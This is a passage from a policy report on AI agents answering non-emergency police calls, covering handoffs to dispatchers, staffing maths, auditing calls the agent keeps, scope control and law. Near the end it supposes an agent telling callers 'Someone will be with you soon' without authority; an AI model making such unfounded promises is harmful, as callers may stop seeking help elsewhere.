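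At a council hearing on September 8, 2026, Fire Chief Harold Scoggins took a narrower view of the city's role than the judge had. He said tracking such calls was up to AMR because calls sent to the nurse line "are now out of our system" (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). A presenter at the same hearing said "It's gone" about a diverted call (Steen, 2026, *Gun violence "crisis" prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*).

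Councilmember Bob Kettle, who now chairs the committee, wants the city to track the waits and consider time limits. AMR would have to agree, because in September 2025 it signed a new five-year contract with the same exemption. Officials also told the council that the University of Washington is evaluating the AI prompts. That evaluation will be of limited use if the evaluators can't follow callers after the transfer.

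Another councilmember, Rob Saka, wanted humans to remain in the loop "end to end", as quoted in KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). That is a sensible demand, but people had answered every one of Hogan's calls, and no single person was responsible for getting her an ambulance.

### How other cities keep hold of transferred callers

Beekman's *Seattle patient’s 10-hour wait for ambulance raises concerns about 911 triage systems* shows that some cities with nurse lines keep callers within their own system. Vancouver, Washington, also uses AMR, but the city applies its usual time limits to ambulances that nurses order and can penalise the company for delays. In Washington, D.C., nurses send callers who need an ambulance back to 911, which dispatches it under the same standards as any other. The D.C. contract also requires a nurse in the 911 centre, linked computer systems and a check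 of the caller's medical history.

Fort Worth, Texas, had the safeguard that would have helped Hogan most directly. Repeated calls from the same patient, or an unexpected ambulance delay, automatically triggered an upgrade. The patient might then speak to a nurse again or get a visit from a paramedic. Hogan would probably have met both conditions, because she called back four times and her ambulance was hours later than the nurse had recommended.

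The comparison describes rules and contracts but gives no figures for how many patients were harmed under each. Spokane exempts its nurse-ordered ambulances much as Seattle does. Without tracking, a city can't tell whether waits like Hogan's are common or extremely rare.

### Details that never reached the officers

On November 22, 2014, a man called 911 in Cleveland, Ohio, to report someone pointing a gun at people in a playground. He said that the person was "probably a juvenile" and the gun "probably fake", according to the US Justice Department. The dispatcher told officers that a male kept pulling out a gun and pointing it at people, but did not pass on either of those details. Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had a toy gun, died after an officer shot him within two seconds of opening the patrol car's door.

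The call taker who spoke to the man did not pass the details to the dispatcher at the same centre who sent the officers, according to the city's disciplinary charges. The Las Vegas Review-Journal (2017) reported that the call taker was suspended for eight days. Nobody can know whether the officer would have acted differently with the full report. The Justice Department found too little evidence to prosecute the officers, but concluded that they believed they were going to a playground where a grown man had a real gun.

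Both missing details were expressions of doubt. Summaries tend to drop these because "a male with a gun" is shorter and sounds more useful than "someone, probably a child, with a gun that is probably fake".

Paul Taylor tested how much such information affects officers in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*. In the study, 306 serving officers heard a report of a possible trespasser. Some, chosen at random, also heard an update on the way, either that the man seemed to be holding a gun or that he seemed to be talking on a phone. Each officer then faced a man on the screen of a firearms simulator. The man had his hand in his pocket, then pulled out either a phone or a gun and pointed it at the officer.

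Force Science News' *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* gives the share of officers who shot the man when he was holding only a phone:

| Update from dispatch | Officers who shot |
|---|---|
| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% |
| None | 28% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% |

All the officers who faced a gun fired, whatever they had heard. It seemed to Taylor that those expecting a phone fired much later, a delay that could get an officer killed.

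The exact percentages may not carry over to the street, because there were only about 50 officers in each combination of update and video, and a simulator doesn't let an officer park further away or take cover. But the differences are too large to be chance, and they suggest that wrong information can be worse than none. If dispatch always says what the man is holding, and is right a share x of the time when he has a phone, then 6x + 62(1 − x) percent of officers shoot him. That is below the 28% who shoot when dispatch doesn't say what he is holding only if x is more than about 61%. An AI agent that fills in a "weapon" field with its best guess could easily be right less often than that on a confused call.

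Accurate information can also become wrong before anyone uses it. In 2021 Seattle medics waited outside the home of William Yurek, who was dying of a heart attack, because a caution note on his address called for a police escort. According to Fortune (2023), his family said in a lawsuit that the note concerned a previous tenant. The city paid $1.86 million. KTVZ's *Seattle to pay nearly $2M in man’s death* reports that the city's caution notes about people now expire after 365 days unless someone reviews and renews them. The loud-music scope excludes addresses with a record of violence, so an agent that hands over a call because of such a record should state its date and whom it concerned.

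### What structured handoffs achieved in hospitals

Hospitals have studied handoffs more than call centres have, because doctors hand over all their patients at every change of shift. The best-known method is I-PASS, named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the doctor taking over repeats the main points back, which can reveal a misunderstanding while the other doctor is still there to correct it.

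Researchers tested I-PASS with resident doctors at nine hospitals. They counted medical errors for six months before the change, trained the doctors over the next six months, and counted errors again for six months afterwards. Medical Xpress (2014) gives the main results, which cover 10,740 admissions:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Injuries from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |

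*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* reports that handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before the program and 2.5 minutes after, a difference that could be due to chance.

Every hospital made the change, so there was no comparison group, and other improvements during those eighteen months could account for some of the reduction. This is less likely because injuries nobody could have prevented hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), which suggests that the patients in the second period weren't just healthier. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, so adopting the method doesn't guarantee an improvement.

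Later research is more mixed. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handoffs and found that eight of nine elements of quality were notably better 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions did not fall significantly. *A Surgical Handover System for Patient Physiology and Safety* found better patient outcomes with a structured system in two surgical departments. However, *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of 41 studies, found that nearly all only compared results before and after a change, and it rated most of the evidence at the lowest level.

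Most of this research concerns colleagues on the same ward, who can ask each other questions later. A review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, excluded transfers to another institution, the kind of handoff Hogan went through. A police department can reasonably borrow the structure of I-PASS, but it shouldn't expect to cut its errors by 23%.

### A procedure for handing over a call

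An AI agent can stay on dozens of lines at once, so it never needs to leave a caller alone in a queue until a person picks up. A human call taker who waits with the caller can't answer the next call.

For the loud-music call, the procedure could go like this:

1. The software puts the case on the dispatchers' screens at its new priority as soon as the handover starts, so that someone can send officers even if nobody is free to talk.
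2. It plays the caller a fixed message: a dispatcher is coming, and the caller should stay on the line if it is safe.
3. The agent stays on the line, asks whether anything has changed, and adds the answers to the case.
4. A dispatcher accepts the case, and the software records the dispatcher's name and the time. A ringing phone, a voicemail box or another AI agent doesn't count as acceptance.
5. The dispatcher reads the summary and repeats the main facts to the caller, who can correct them.
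6. If no one has accepted after 30 seconds, the software also rings the 911 call takers. After 60 seconds it alerts the shift supervisor, who must take the call or decide from the summary whether to send officers.
7. If the caller rings back later, the software reopens the same case and alerts whoever accepted it.

The times are examples. A caller who reports a weapon should go to the 911 call takers at once.

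An agent can't be held responsible for a case as an employee can, so the department has to decide who is responsible for the case until someone accepts it. The shift supervisor is probably the best choice, because they can move staff between queues. If the case goes to an outside organisation, such as a nurse line, the department should keep it open until that organisation reports what happened.

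A centre should measure a caller's wait from first contact until help arrives or somebody decides that the caller doesn't need it. Hogan's wait was ten hours and 11 minutes from her first call to the voicemail, but six hours from her last call. A centre that restarted the clock at every contact would have recorded the shorter time, so its service would have looked better because she kept calling.

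The summary can follow the five parts of I-PASS:

| Part | For the loud-music call |
|---|---|
| Severity | Possible violence happening now |
| Summary | Music next door since ten. At minute four the caller said, "There's a woman screaming." |
| Action needed | Decide whether to send officers |
| Situation | The caller is at home next door. Not known: who is in the house, whether anyone has a weapon |
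| Repeating back | The dispatcher asks, "You heard a woman screaming at number 14. Can you still hear her?" |

A dispatcher should be able to take in the summary in about ten seconds and get the rest from the caller, though two and a half minutes may be fine for a patient asleep on a ward.

The software should copy the words that set off the trigger straight from the transcript, because an agent that rephrased them could misunderstand them, write "caller reports loud guests", and pass the mistake on to the dispatcher. Dispatchers should also have a button that replays those few seconds of the call, in case the transcript is wrong. The handoff should include a separate line for what is not known, since a dispatcher could read a missing entry for weapons as "no weapons".

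### How many people need to be free

The procedure fails if nobody is free to answer. Suppose the agent hands over 20 calls an hour and each takes a dispatcher six minutes. That is two hours of work every hour, which two dispatchers could just keep up with if the calls arrived at even intervals. But calls arrive at random, and a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917 gives the chance that a caller finds everyone busy.

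If L is the workload (here, 20 × 6 ÷ 60 = 2) and n is the number of staff, then:

- B = (Lⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − L)
- chance of waiting = B ÷ (1 + L + L² ÷ 2! + … + Lⁿ⁻¹ ÷ (n − 1)! + B)

With three staff, B is (8 ÷ 6) × 3 = 4, and the other terms add up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The chance of waiting is 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. More staff reduce it quickly:

| Staff | Share of time each is busy | Callers who wait | Average wait for those who wait | Callers who wait over a minute |
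|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 6 minutes | 38% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 3 minutes | 12% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 2 minutes | 4% |

To keep waits rare, the department needs dispatchers who are free more than half the time. If a manager looking for savings sees five dispatchers who are busy 40% of the time and cuts two of them, nearly half of the callers handed over would have to wait. The dispatchers can do other work between handovers, but only work they can drop immediately, which rules out taking other 911 calls.

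The number of handovers depends on how cautious the agent is. In the cumulative-sum example, the lower threshold would send about 405 of every 1,000 calls to a dispatcher, and the higher one about 24. On a line that takes 50 calls an hour, that is about 20 handovers an hour with the lower threshold and about one with the higher. The lower threshold catches more fights, but if the department doesn't have enough staff, using it may only move the delay from the agent to the queue.

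At a small centre with two handovers an hour and one dispatcher free to take them, 20% of callers would wait. A second dispatcher would cut that to about 2%, but a centre with three people on the night shift may not be able to spare one. It could arrange for a neighbouring centre to take the overflow, provided that the summary and the clock move with the call.

The order of the queue matters almost as much as its length. With three staff, the average wait is two minutes and 40 seconds, including callers who don't wait at all. If a tenth of the handovers involve a hard trigger, such as screaming, and the software puts them at the front, their average wait falls to 57 seconds and everyone else's rises by 11 seconds.

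### Why surges break the calculation

The formula assumes a steady average. In a storm, the number of handovers may double within minutes:

| Handovers an hour | 3 staff | 4 staff | 5 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% wait | 17% wait | 6% wait |
| 30 | Queue keeps growing | 51% wait | 24% wait |
| 40 | Queue keeps growing | Queue keeps growing | 55% wait |

At 40 handovers an hour and six minutes a call, four people can keep up only if they are never idle, so they fall behind and don't catch up until the storm passes. Calls may also take longer in a storm. At eight minutes each, five people can finish only 37 or 38 an hour, so they fall behind too.

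The formula also treats calls as independent, which is least accurate in large emergencies, when delays matter most. If eight people report the same explosion within a minute, at least three of them will wait for one of five dispatchers, however quiet the rest of the hour is. An agent can make the surge more sudden, because it answers all the callers at once and then tries to hand them over at about the same time. Without the agent, many of them would still be on hold waiting for a first answer. But with it, the dispatchers know what each waiting caller has said.

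The fallback is also weakest in a surge. On an ordinary evening with four staff, up to three handovers an hour would still be waiting after 30 seconds and ring through to the 911 call takers, who could probably handle them. During a storm, many more would ring through, and the 911 call takers would have a queue of their own.

A department should therefore decide in advance what changes when, say, five handovers are waiting. It could call in off-duty staff, send overflow to a neighbouring centre, and have one dispatcher stop answering calls to read the waiting summaries and send officers wherever the caller's words justify it. It could also raise the threshold for weak signs, such as a hesitation, but should leave the hard triggers on. Waiting callers should hear an honest estimate of the delay and what to do if things get worse. Hogan waited 37 minutes and called three times before anyone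 told her the ambulance would take hours.

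## Checking the agent in use and deciding who may widen its scope

When the agent hands the loud-music call to a dispatcher, the dispatcher soon learns whether anyone is in danger, but if the agent keeps the call, usually nobody finds out. A department therefore sees needless transfers every day but may never hear about an assault the agent missed.

This can distort decisions about scope. Suppose the 1,000 calls in the earlier example all arrive in one day. The agent transfers 108 of them to dispatchers, who find that 99 were routine. It keeps the other 892, including one serious call that goes unnoticed. Anyone who looked only at the transfers would conclude that the agent is too cautious.

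San Diego County's agent seems to have taken on more calls in roughly this way. *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls*, an account by the agent's supplier, Motorola Solutions, attributes the result to finding types of call that the agent was transferring "unnecessarily" and writing procedures for it to handle them. This is a sensible way to find candidates for a wider scope, but a department has to look just as hard for calls that the agent should have transferred and didn't.

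### A Swedish study of closed cases

Dispatch nurses in two Swedish regions can decide that a caller doesn't need emergency care, and either refer them to a clinic or advice line or end the call. *Using trigger tools to identify triage errors by ambulance dispatch nurses* (Spangler, Edmark and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened to these callers over four months. Its method is a good model for auditing an AI agent.

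The researchers used callers' personal identity numbers to find hospital records for the following week. Of 1,089 adults, 258 (24%) had visited an emergency department. Two senior nurses read the records and found 32 possible harms and 48 cases that were hard to classify. They then reviewed these cases with the medical directors of both dispatch centres, and the group listened to recordings of the original calls.

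The group confirmed six avoidable harms, or 0.55% of the 1,089 cases. One patient with an inflamed bowel got antibiotics late, which may have contributed to permanent harm. Staff, patients and relatives could all report errors, but nobody had reported any of the six. *Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents* (Packendorff, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) likewise warns that incident reports can miss harm in ambulance care. A department that has received no complaints about its agent therefore has little evidence that the agent is safe.

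The nurses' decision-support software would have sent an ambulance in all six cases, but in three the nurse had not used it, and in the other three the nurse had overridden its recommendation. An agent that has to follow a protocol could avoid this kind of mistake, though it would still miss cases where the protocol was wrong.

The 0.55% figure is based on only six harms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. The figure may also be too low, because Spangler and colleagues had to exclude 787 of 1,876 cases, mostly because the nurse had not recorded a valid identity number. Common reasons were that somebody else had called for the patient or that the patient's mental state was impaired, and such patients may well have been at higher risk.

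The study also left out patients who got worse in a way no nurse could reasonably have foreseen. That is fair when judging nurses, but a deployer should count these patients too.

### Where to look for missed cases

All six harmed patients were among the 99 admitted to hospital within a week. A reviewer reading those 99 records would have found one harm for every 17 records, compared with one for every 182 chosen at random. A random audit of 5% of the cases would have had a 74% chance of missing all six.

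Spangler and colleagues recommend reviewing admissions within three days of the call, which would have caught five of the six harms but missed the sixth, a patient who arrived after 73 hours. A police department could start by reviewing cases the agent kept that were followed within three days by a 911 call from the same number or address, a visit by officers or an ambulance run. Three days suits medical harm, but violence in a home may take weeks to resurface, so the department should also search over a longer period. If it can't get hospital records, it could ask the ambulance service to do the matching and return only the case numbers that need review.

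Linking records for every caller gives more information than following up only those who come back. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance* linked records for 12,653 people with suspected COVID-19. Of the 2,000 who did not get an ambulance, 70 (3.5%) died or needed organ support within 30 days. So did 1,335 of those who got an ambulance, which means that 70 of 1,405 serious cases were missed, a miss rate of 5%. Some of the 70 may have become seriously ill only after the call.

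The department can also search closed cases for warning signs. One is a very short call. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* describes an Italian study of patients who died after an operator had rated them as non-urgent. The study found that their calls were shorter and that operators had gathered too little vital information. Other signs include a caller who hung up during the safety questions, or a trigger word that appears only when different speech software transcribes the recording. Different software is important because the agent's own transcript will contain its mishearings.

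These searches won't find callers who never mentioned the screaming and never rang again. To find them, staff have to phone people back and ask what happened. They should leave no details on voicemail, in case someone dangerous hears the message. Callers who don't answer count as unknown, so if staff reach 1,800 of 3,000 callers, the other 1,200 outcomes are unknown.

### How many cases to audit

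Searching cases for warning signs is the quickest way to find mistakes, but it can't show how common they are, because staff deliberately pick suspicious cases. A department needs a separate random sample to measure that.

The rule of three, used earlier for old calls, also sets the size of this sample. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failure. The rule comes from the chance of finding no serious case among n random kept cases. If the residual risk is p, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. Setting it equal to 5% gives np ≈ 3.

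If the agent keeps 892 cases a day and staff audit 5% of them, they check about 45 a day and reach 3,000 in 67 days. At four minutes a call, the audit takes three hours of listening a day, plus the time to phone callers back. Listening to every case the agent keeps would take 59 hours a day. In Volusia County, one supervisor oversees the calls that the AI handles, according to Police1. One person could audit a 5% sample of this caseload but could not check all of it.

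Even one failure makes the audit much longer:

| Serious cases found | Upper limit on the risk | Audited cases needed to show a risk below 0.1% | Days at 5% of 892 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ n | 3,000 | 67 |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ n | 4,740 | 106 |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ n | 6,300 | 141 |
| 3 | 7.75 ÷ n | 7,750 | 174 |

With one serious case in 3,000, the best estimate of the risk is 0.03%, but the upper limit rises from 0.10% to 0.16%. If the department then extends the audit up to three times, stopping once the upper limit falls below 0.1%, an agent whose true risk is exactly 0.1% has about an 11% chance of passing instead of 5%. The department should therefore decide how many cases to audit and how many failures to permit before it starts.

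A longer audit that allows a few failures is also less likely to reject a good agent. An agent with a true risk of 0.03% has a 41% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure, but a 79% chance of passing an audit of 7,750 cases that allows three failures.

All these figures hold only if auditors recognise every serious case they check. If recordings and call-backs reveal only half of the serious cases, 3,000 clean audits show a risk below 0.2%, not 0.1%. Auditors also need precise definitions. Spangler and colleagues had two nurses classify the same cases. The nurses agreed 98.5% of the time on whether a patient had visited an emergency department, but only 62.5% of the time on whether the patient had received more than primary care.

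### Why each case type and language needs its own sample

If 2% of the kept calls are in Vietnamese, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 of them. Even if none of those was serious, the risk for Vietnamese speakers could still be as high as 5%, though the overall result looks excellent. The agent might mistranslate a common Vietnamese phrase for saying that somebody is being hit, and that phrase might not appear in any of the 60 calls.

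The same problem affects rare types of case. Four case types in three languages make 12 groups, which would need 36,000 audits in total. At 45 a day, these would take more than two years. Staff can reduce the delay by sampling small groups more heavily. For example, if they audit all 18 or so Vietnamese calls a day, they reach 3,000 in about five and a half months. Until then, the department could limit the agent on Vietnamese calls to answering questions, and send any reported incident to a person.

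### San Diego's 71%

Public reports on AI agents seldom give a residual risk. More often they give a *deflection rate*, the share of calls that end without reaching a person. This rate measures how much work the agent saves, but it counts a call the same way whether the caller got the right answer, hung up in frustration, or mentioned screaming and was misheard by the agent.

Motorola Solutions reports a 71% deflection rate for San Diego County. News reports name Hyper as the supplier, but the City of Scottsdale's *Scottsdale Police to launch AI-assisted system for non-emergency calls* calls the product "Motorola HYPER", so the accounts probably describe the same agent. The county's own early figures are in Government Technology's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026):

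| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 20% | Sheriff's Office, after one week | Non-emergency calls diverted from 911 dispatchers |
| Nearly half | Sheriff's Office, forecast | The same, once ten people start answering calls from home |
| 71% | Motorola Solutions | "Deflection", without a definition |

The 20% and 71% figures probably measure different things, so the rise may not show rapid improvement. The Sheriff's Office counted a call as diverted if it didn't go to a 911 dispatcher, and its communications coordinator said most callers would probably still reach a real person. The forecast depends largely on hiring people. If Motorola Solutions also counts calls that the home-based staff answer, the agent handles fewer than 71% of calls alone.

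The total behind the 71% is also unclear. Motorola Solutions gives the number of non-emergency calls as both 350,000 and 250,000 a year, and Government Technology puts it at nearly 400,000. The 71% could therefore be anywhere from 177,500 to about 284,000 calls. If 0.1% of those were serious, the agent would be keeping about 178 to 284 serious calls a year, and if 0.01% were, about 18 to 28. We can't tell from the deflection rate which share of serious calls is closer to the truth, and Motorola Solutions gives no figure for missed emergencies.

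The accounts even differ on how long the project took. Motorola Solutions describes a five-week deployment that went live around the clock in February 2026, while Government Technology reported a launch on March 6 after a year of onboarding and testing. Both could be accurate if "deployment" means only the final set-up. Still, a department should treat a vendor's numbers as unverified until it can reproduce them from its own logs.

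Some deflected calls only move elsewhere. When people call the wrong agency, San Diego's agent gives them the right number, which saves them a long wait on hold, but the other agency still has to answer. Kane reports that administrative calls in Arlington fell by 22,167 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. The county had also hired a contractor to handle towing notifications, so not all of the drop can be attributed to the AI.

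Waiting time is a better measure of what callers gain. On one Tuesday after San Diego's launch, non-emergency callers who were sent to a 911 dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. Two days are too few to show a lasting improvement, but the county could easily publish the figure every month. It could also report the number of kept cases audited, the number found to be serious, and the share of callers who hung up or called again within three days.

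### Starting small

A department could introduce each case type in stages:

1. The agent marks the calls it would keep while people handle them, as call takers did with telephone reports before the differential response test.
2. The agent takes about 45 of these calls a day in one language, and staff audit every one.
3. Once the audit meets the limit, the agent takes all eligible calls of that type, and staff audit 5%.

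Auditing every call in a small launch takes the same staff time as auditing 5% of 892 calls a day, and finishes just as soon. But it exposes only 3,000 callers to an agent that nobody has checked, compared with about 60,000 in a full launch. Auditors in the small launch also see the agent's first mistake when it happens, while those in the full launch see only one mistake in 20, so on average the agent will have made 20 by the time they find one.

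Some agencies already start gradually. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts planned a phased rollout of its multilingual agent, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Arlington spent about 30 days recording why people called before its system diverted anyone. A phased launch protects callers only if somebody checks the results before each new phase, and a timetable agreed with the vendor may not allow for those checks.

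### Who may change the scope

One named person should be responsible for the agent's scope and the audit. Otherwise, the vendor and the department may each assume that the other is checking the cases the agent keeps, and those cases can go untracked, like the ambulances that Seattle's nurse line ordered.

The owner shouldn't have to approve a pause. One-way authority can apply to people as well as software, so that many people may narrow the scope but few may widen it:

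| Change | Who may make it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent, or remove a case type | Any shift supervisor | Nothing |
| Restore a case type after a pause | The owner | Staff find the cause, fix it and test the fix on recordings |
| Add a case type, a language or an action | The police chief, if the owner proposes it | The agent passes the first two stages of the launch |
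| Install a new model, prompt or speech system | The owner | The new version passes the tests for updates |

The vendor doesn't appear in the table, though it may well do the technical work. A new procedure that lets the agent close more calls widens the agent's scope, even if the vendor describes it as a configuration change.

The department also needs a rule that forces a pause, because a supervisor who depends on the agent to keep the queue short may hesitate to stop it. Pausing after every failure would be too strict, since even a good agent will eventually miss something. The rule could instead pause a case type whenever a block of 1,000 random audits contains at least two serious cases. An agent with a true risk of 0.03% would trigger a pause in about 4% of blocks, and one with a risk of 0.5% would trigger it in 96%. Staff should still investigate a single failure within a day, and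 pause the case type immediately if the cause could affect other callers, such as a phrase the agent always misreads.

The case type should also be paused if the audit stops. A busy centre that is short of staff will probably cut the audit before anything else, and the agent will go on closing cases as usual.

### Testing again after an update

An audit applies only to the version of the agent that handled the calls. A new model may be better on average but worse at recognising a particular danger, so strictly speaking the count of clean audits should restart at zero with each update. If the vendor updates the model every month and staff audit 45 calls a day, they will check about 1,340 cases per version. Even if they find no failures, that is too few cases to show that the risk is below 0.22%.

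Staff can reduce the work by running the new version on 3,000 recordings they have already audited and reviewing only those where the old and new versions differ on whether to keep the call. The test should also include every serious call the department has on record, because a random sample may contain none. A recorded caller can't answer a question that the old version never asked, so the new version should still begin with a small share of live calls.

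This works only if the department knows about the update. Its contract should require notice of any change to the model, the prompt or the speech software, and let the department keep the old version until the tests are finished.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate and classify emergency calls or to set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Under a July 2026 amendment, these requirements will apply to emergency call systems from December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by that date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless.

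A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of high-risk software that sorts waiting emergency calls into life-threatening and other calls, while a human call taker decides what to do. Software that only transcribes calls is not high-risk. An agent that decides whether a caller to a non-emergency line has an emergency does much the same job as the sorting software, so a European police force would be wise to assume that the high-risk rules apply.

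SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Commission's guidelines on this as a non-binding draft from May 2026 with no formal timetable for adoption. Most of the technical standards are also unfinished, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

American guidance is less demanding. In a March 2025 fact sheet, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA advises emergency centres to write an AI implementation plan, assess the risks to their data, list what data they hold, restrict access to it and encrypt it. This advice is useful for an audit that handles recordings and medical records, but none of these steps measures how many serious calls the agent wrongly keeps.

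A department can also become liable for what the agent tells callers. McEwen and colleagues concluded from American case law that police are not negligent merely for not responding to members of the public in general, so a department may divert non-emergency calls. But if a dispatcher promises a patrol car and none comes, a court could find negligence, and in some circumstances the department and the city could be liable too. The promise matters in practice because a caller who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it elsewhere.

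Language models can easily make such promises by accident. An agent might try to reassure a caller by saying "Someone will be with you soon" when it has only added a noise complaint to a queue. The department can give the agent fixed wording about what happens next, including any likely delay. McEwen and colleagues recommend telling every caller about likely delays. Auditors can then search transcripts for promises that the agent had no authority to make.

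McEwen and colleagues wrote in 1986, and courts may now take a broader view of a city's duties, as the judge did in Pamela Hogan's case. A department should therefore have a lawyer check the agent's wording before launch and again whenever its scope grows.
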